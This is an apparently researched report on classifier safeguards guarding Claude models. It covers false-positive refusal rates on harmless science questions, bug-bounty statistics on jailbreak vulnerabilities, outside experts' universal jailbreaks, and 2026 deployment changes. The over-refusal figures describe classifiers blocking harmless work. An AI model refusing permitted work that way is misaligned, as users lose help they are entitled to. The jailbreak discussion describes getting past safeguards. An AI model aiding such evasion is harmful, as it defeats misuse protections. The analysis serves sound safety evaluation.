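Some users can also face a high refusal rate even when the average is low. If 1% of requests are about chemistry and biology, and all the refusals fall on those requests, an average refusal rate of 0.05% means the system refuses 5% of them. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and the probe on its own flagged harmless science questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

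### Thirteen vulnerabilities, then two, five and one

Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties on four systems, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions, with answers scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's. Because some systems faced far more attacks than others, the researchers compared vulnerabilities per query.

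| System | Guarded model | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Expected at the first system's rate | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 10.6 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.050% |

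The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the first system, but this is weak evidence of improvement. If the two were equally robust, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. For the final system, that probability is about 15%.

The evidence of improvement is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 18.6 expected at the first system's rate. If the newer systems were no better than the first, a result this good would occur by chance only about 4.5% of the time. These calculations treat each vulnerability as an independent discovery, so the evidence is weaker if one person found several related attacks.

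There is almost no evidence that the final system is more robust than the two-stage system without a probe. At the two-stage system's rate, attackers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and nearly half the time they would find at most one.

The team also changed the conditions before testing the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, let participants practise on old questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones. Practice and higher rewards should have led to more successful attacks. But lower pay for narrow attacks may have discouraged people from reporting one that answered only six questions, which would still have counted as a vulnerability.

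The team also stopped charging participants' queries against a limited credit. If people then tried more variations of each idea, the vulnerabilities found per query would have fallen without any improvement in the classifiers.

The systems also guarded different models, and a newer model may refuse some requests that its classifiers miss. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference had much effect on the comparison between the first two systems, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

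They also report that the quickest discovery against the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest against any other system. But it was the only discovery against the final system, and the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one even if the systems are equally robust. The 30 hours also include only the successful attacker's reported work, out of 1,736 hours for all attackers.

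The clearest limit on these results is that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Bounty participants found none in that system's 569,000 queries. They had found four in the first system, and at the same rate they would have found about 3.3 in the second. The drop looks like good evidence of improvement, but it reflects only the jailbreaks that participants found and chose to submit.

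### Deployed classifiers at the end of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model with safeguards for subjects such as cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A false alarm therefore does less harm, since the user still gets an answer, and an attacker gains less from a flagged request. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers kept sending requests to the older model.

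Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% from January, because one session can contain many requests and the new safeguards covered more subjects. The rate was far higher for some specialised work. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, independent testers could not fully evaluate the model, and on one benchmark the weaker model took over every time.

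Anthropic had also kept some safeguards invisible to users, then apologised and made them visible. Attackers as well as users can now see when a safeguard has blocked a request. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, then brought them back in July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good result against a known attack, but new variants may still work, as they did against KataGo.

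*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking work such as virology that could be used for harm. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the model was more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, that there was no evidence of a critical jailbreak, and that the classifiers would still block some harmless work.

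Cybersecurity is especially difficult because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing, and even a classifier that reads the whole exchange may not be able to tell them apart. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by checking who the user is. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two configurations of one model, released in November. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

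On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause. The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

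CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A miss can do more damage when the guarded model is more capable, so a failure rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next. The classifiers could therefore fall short of the standard without having got worse since January.
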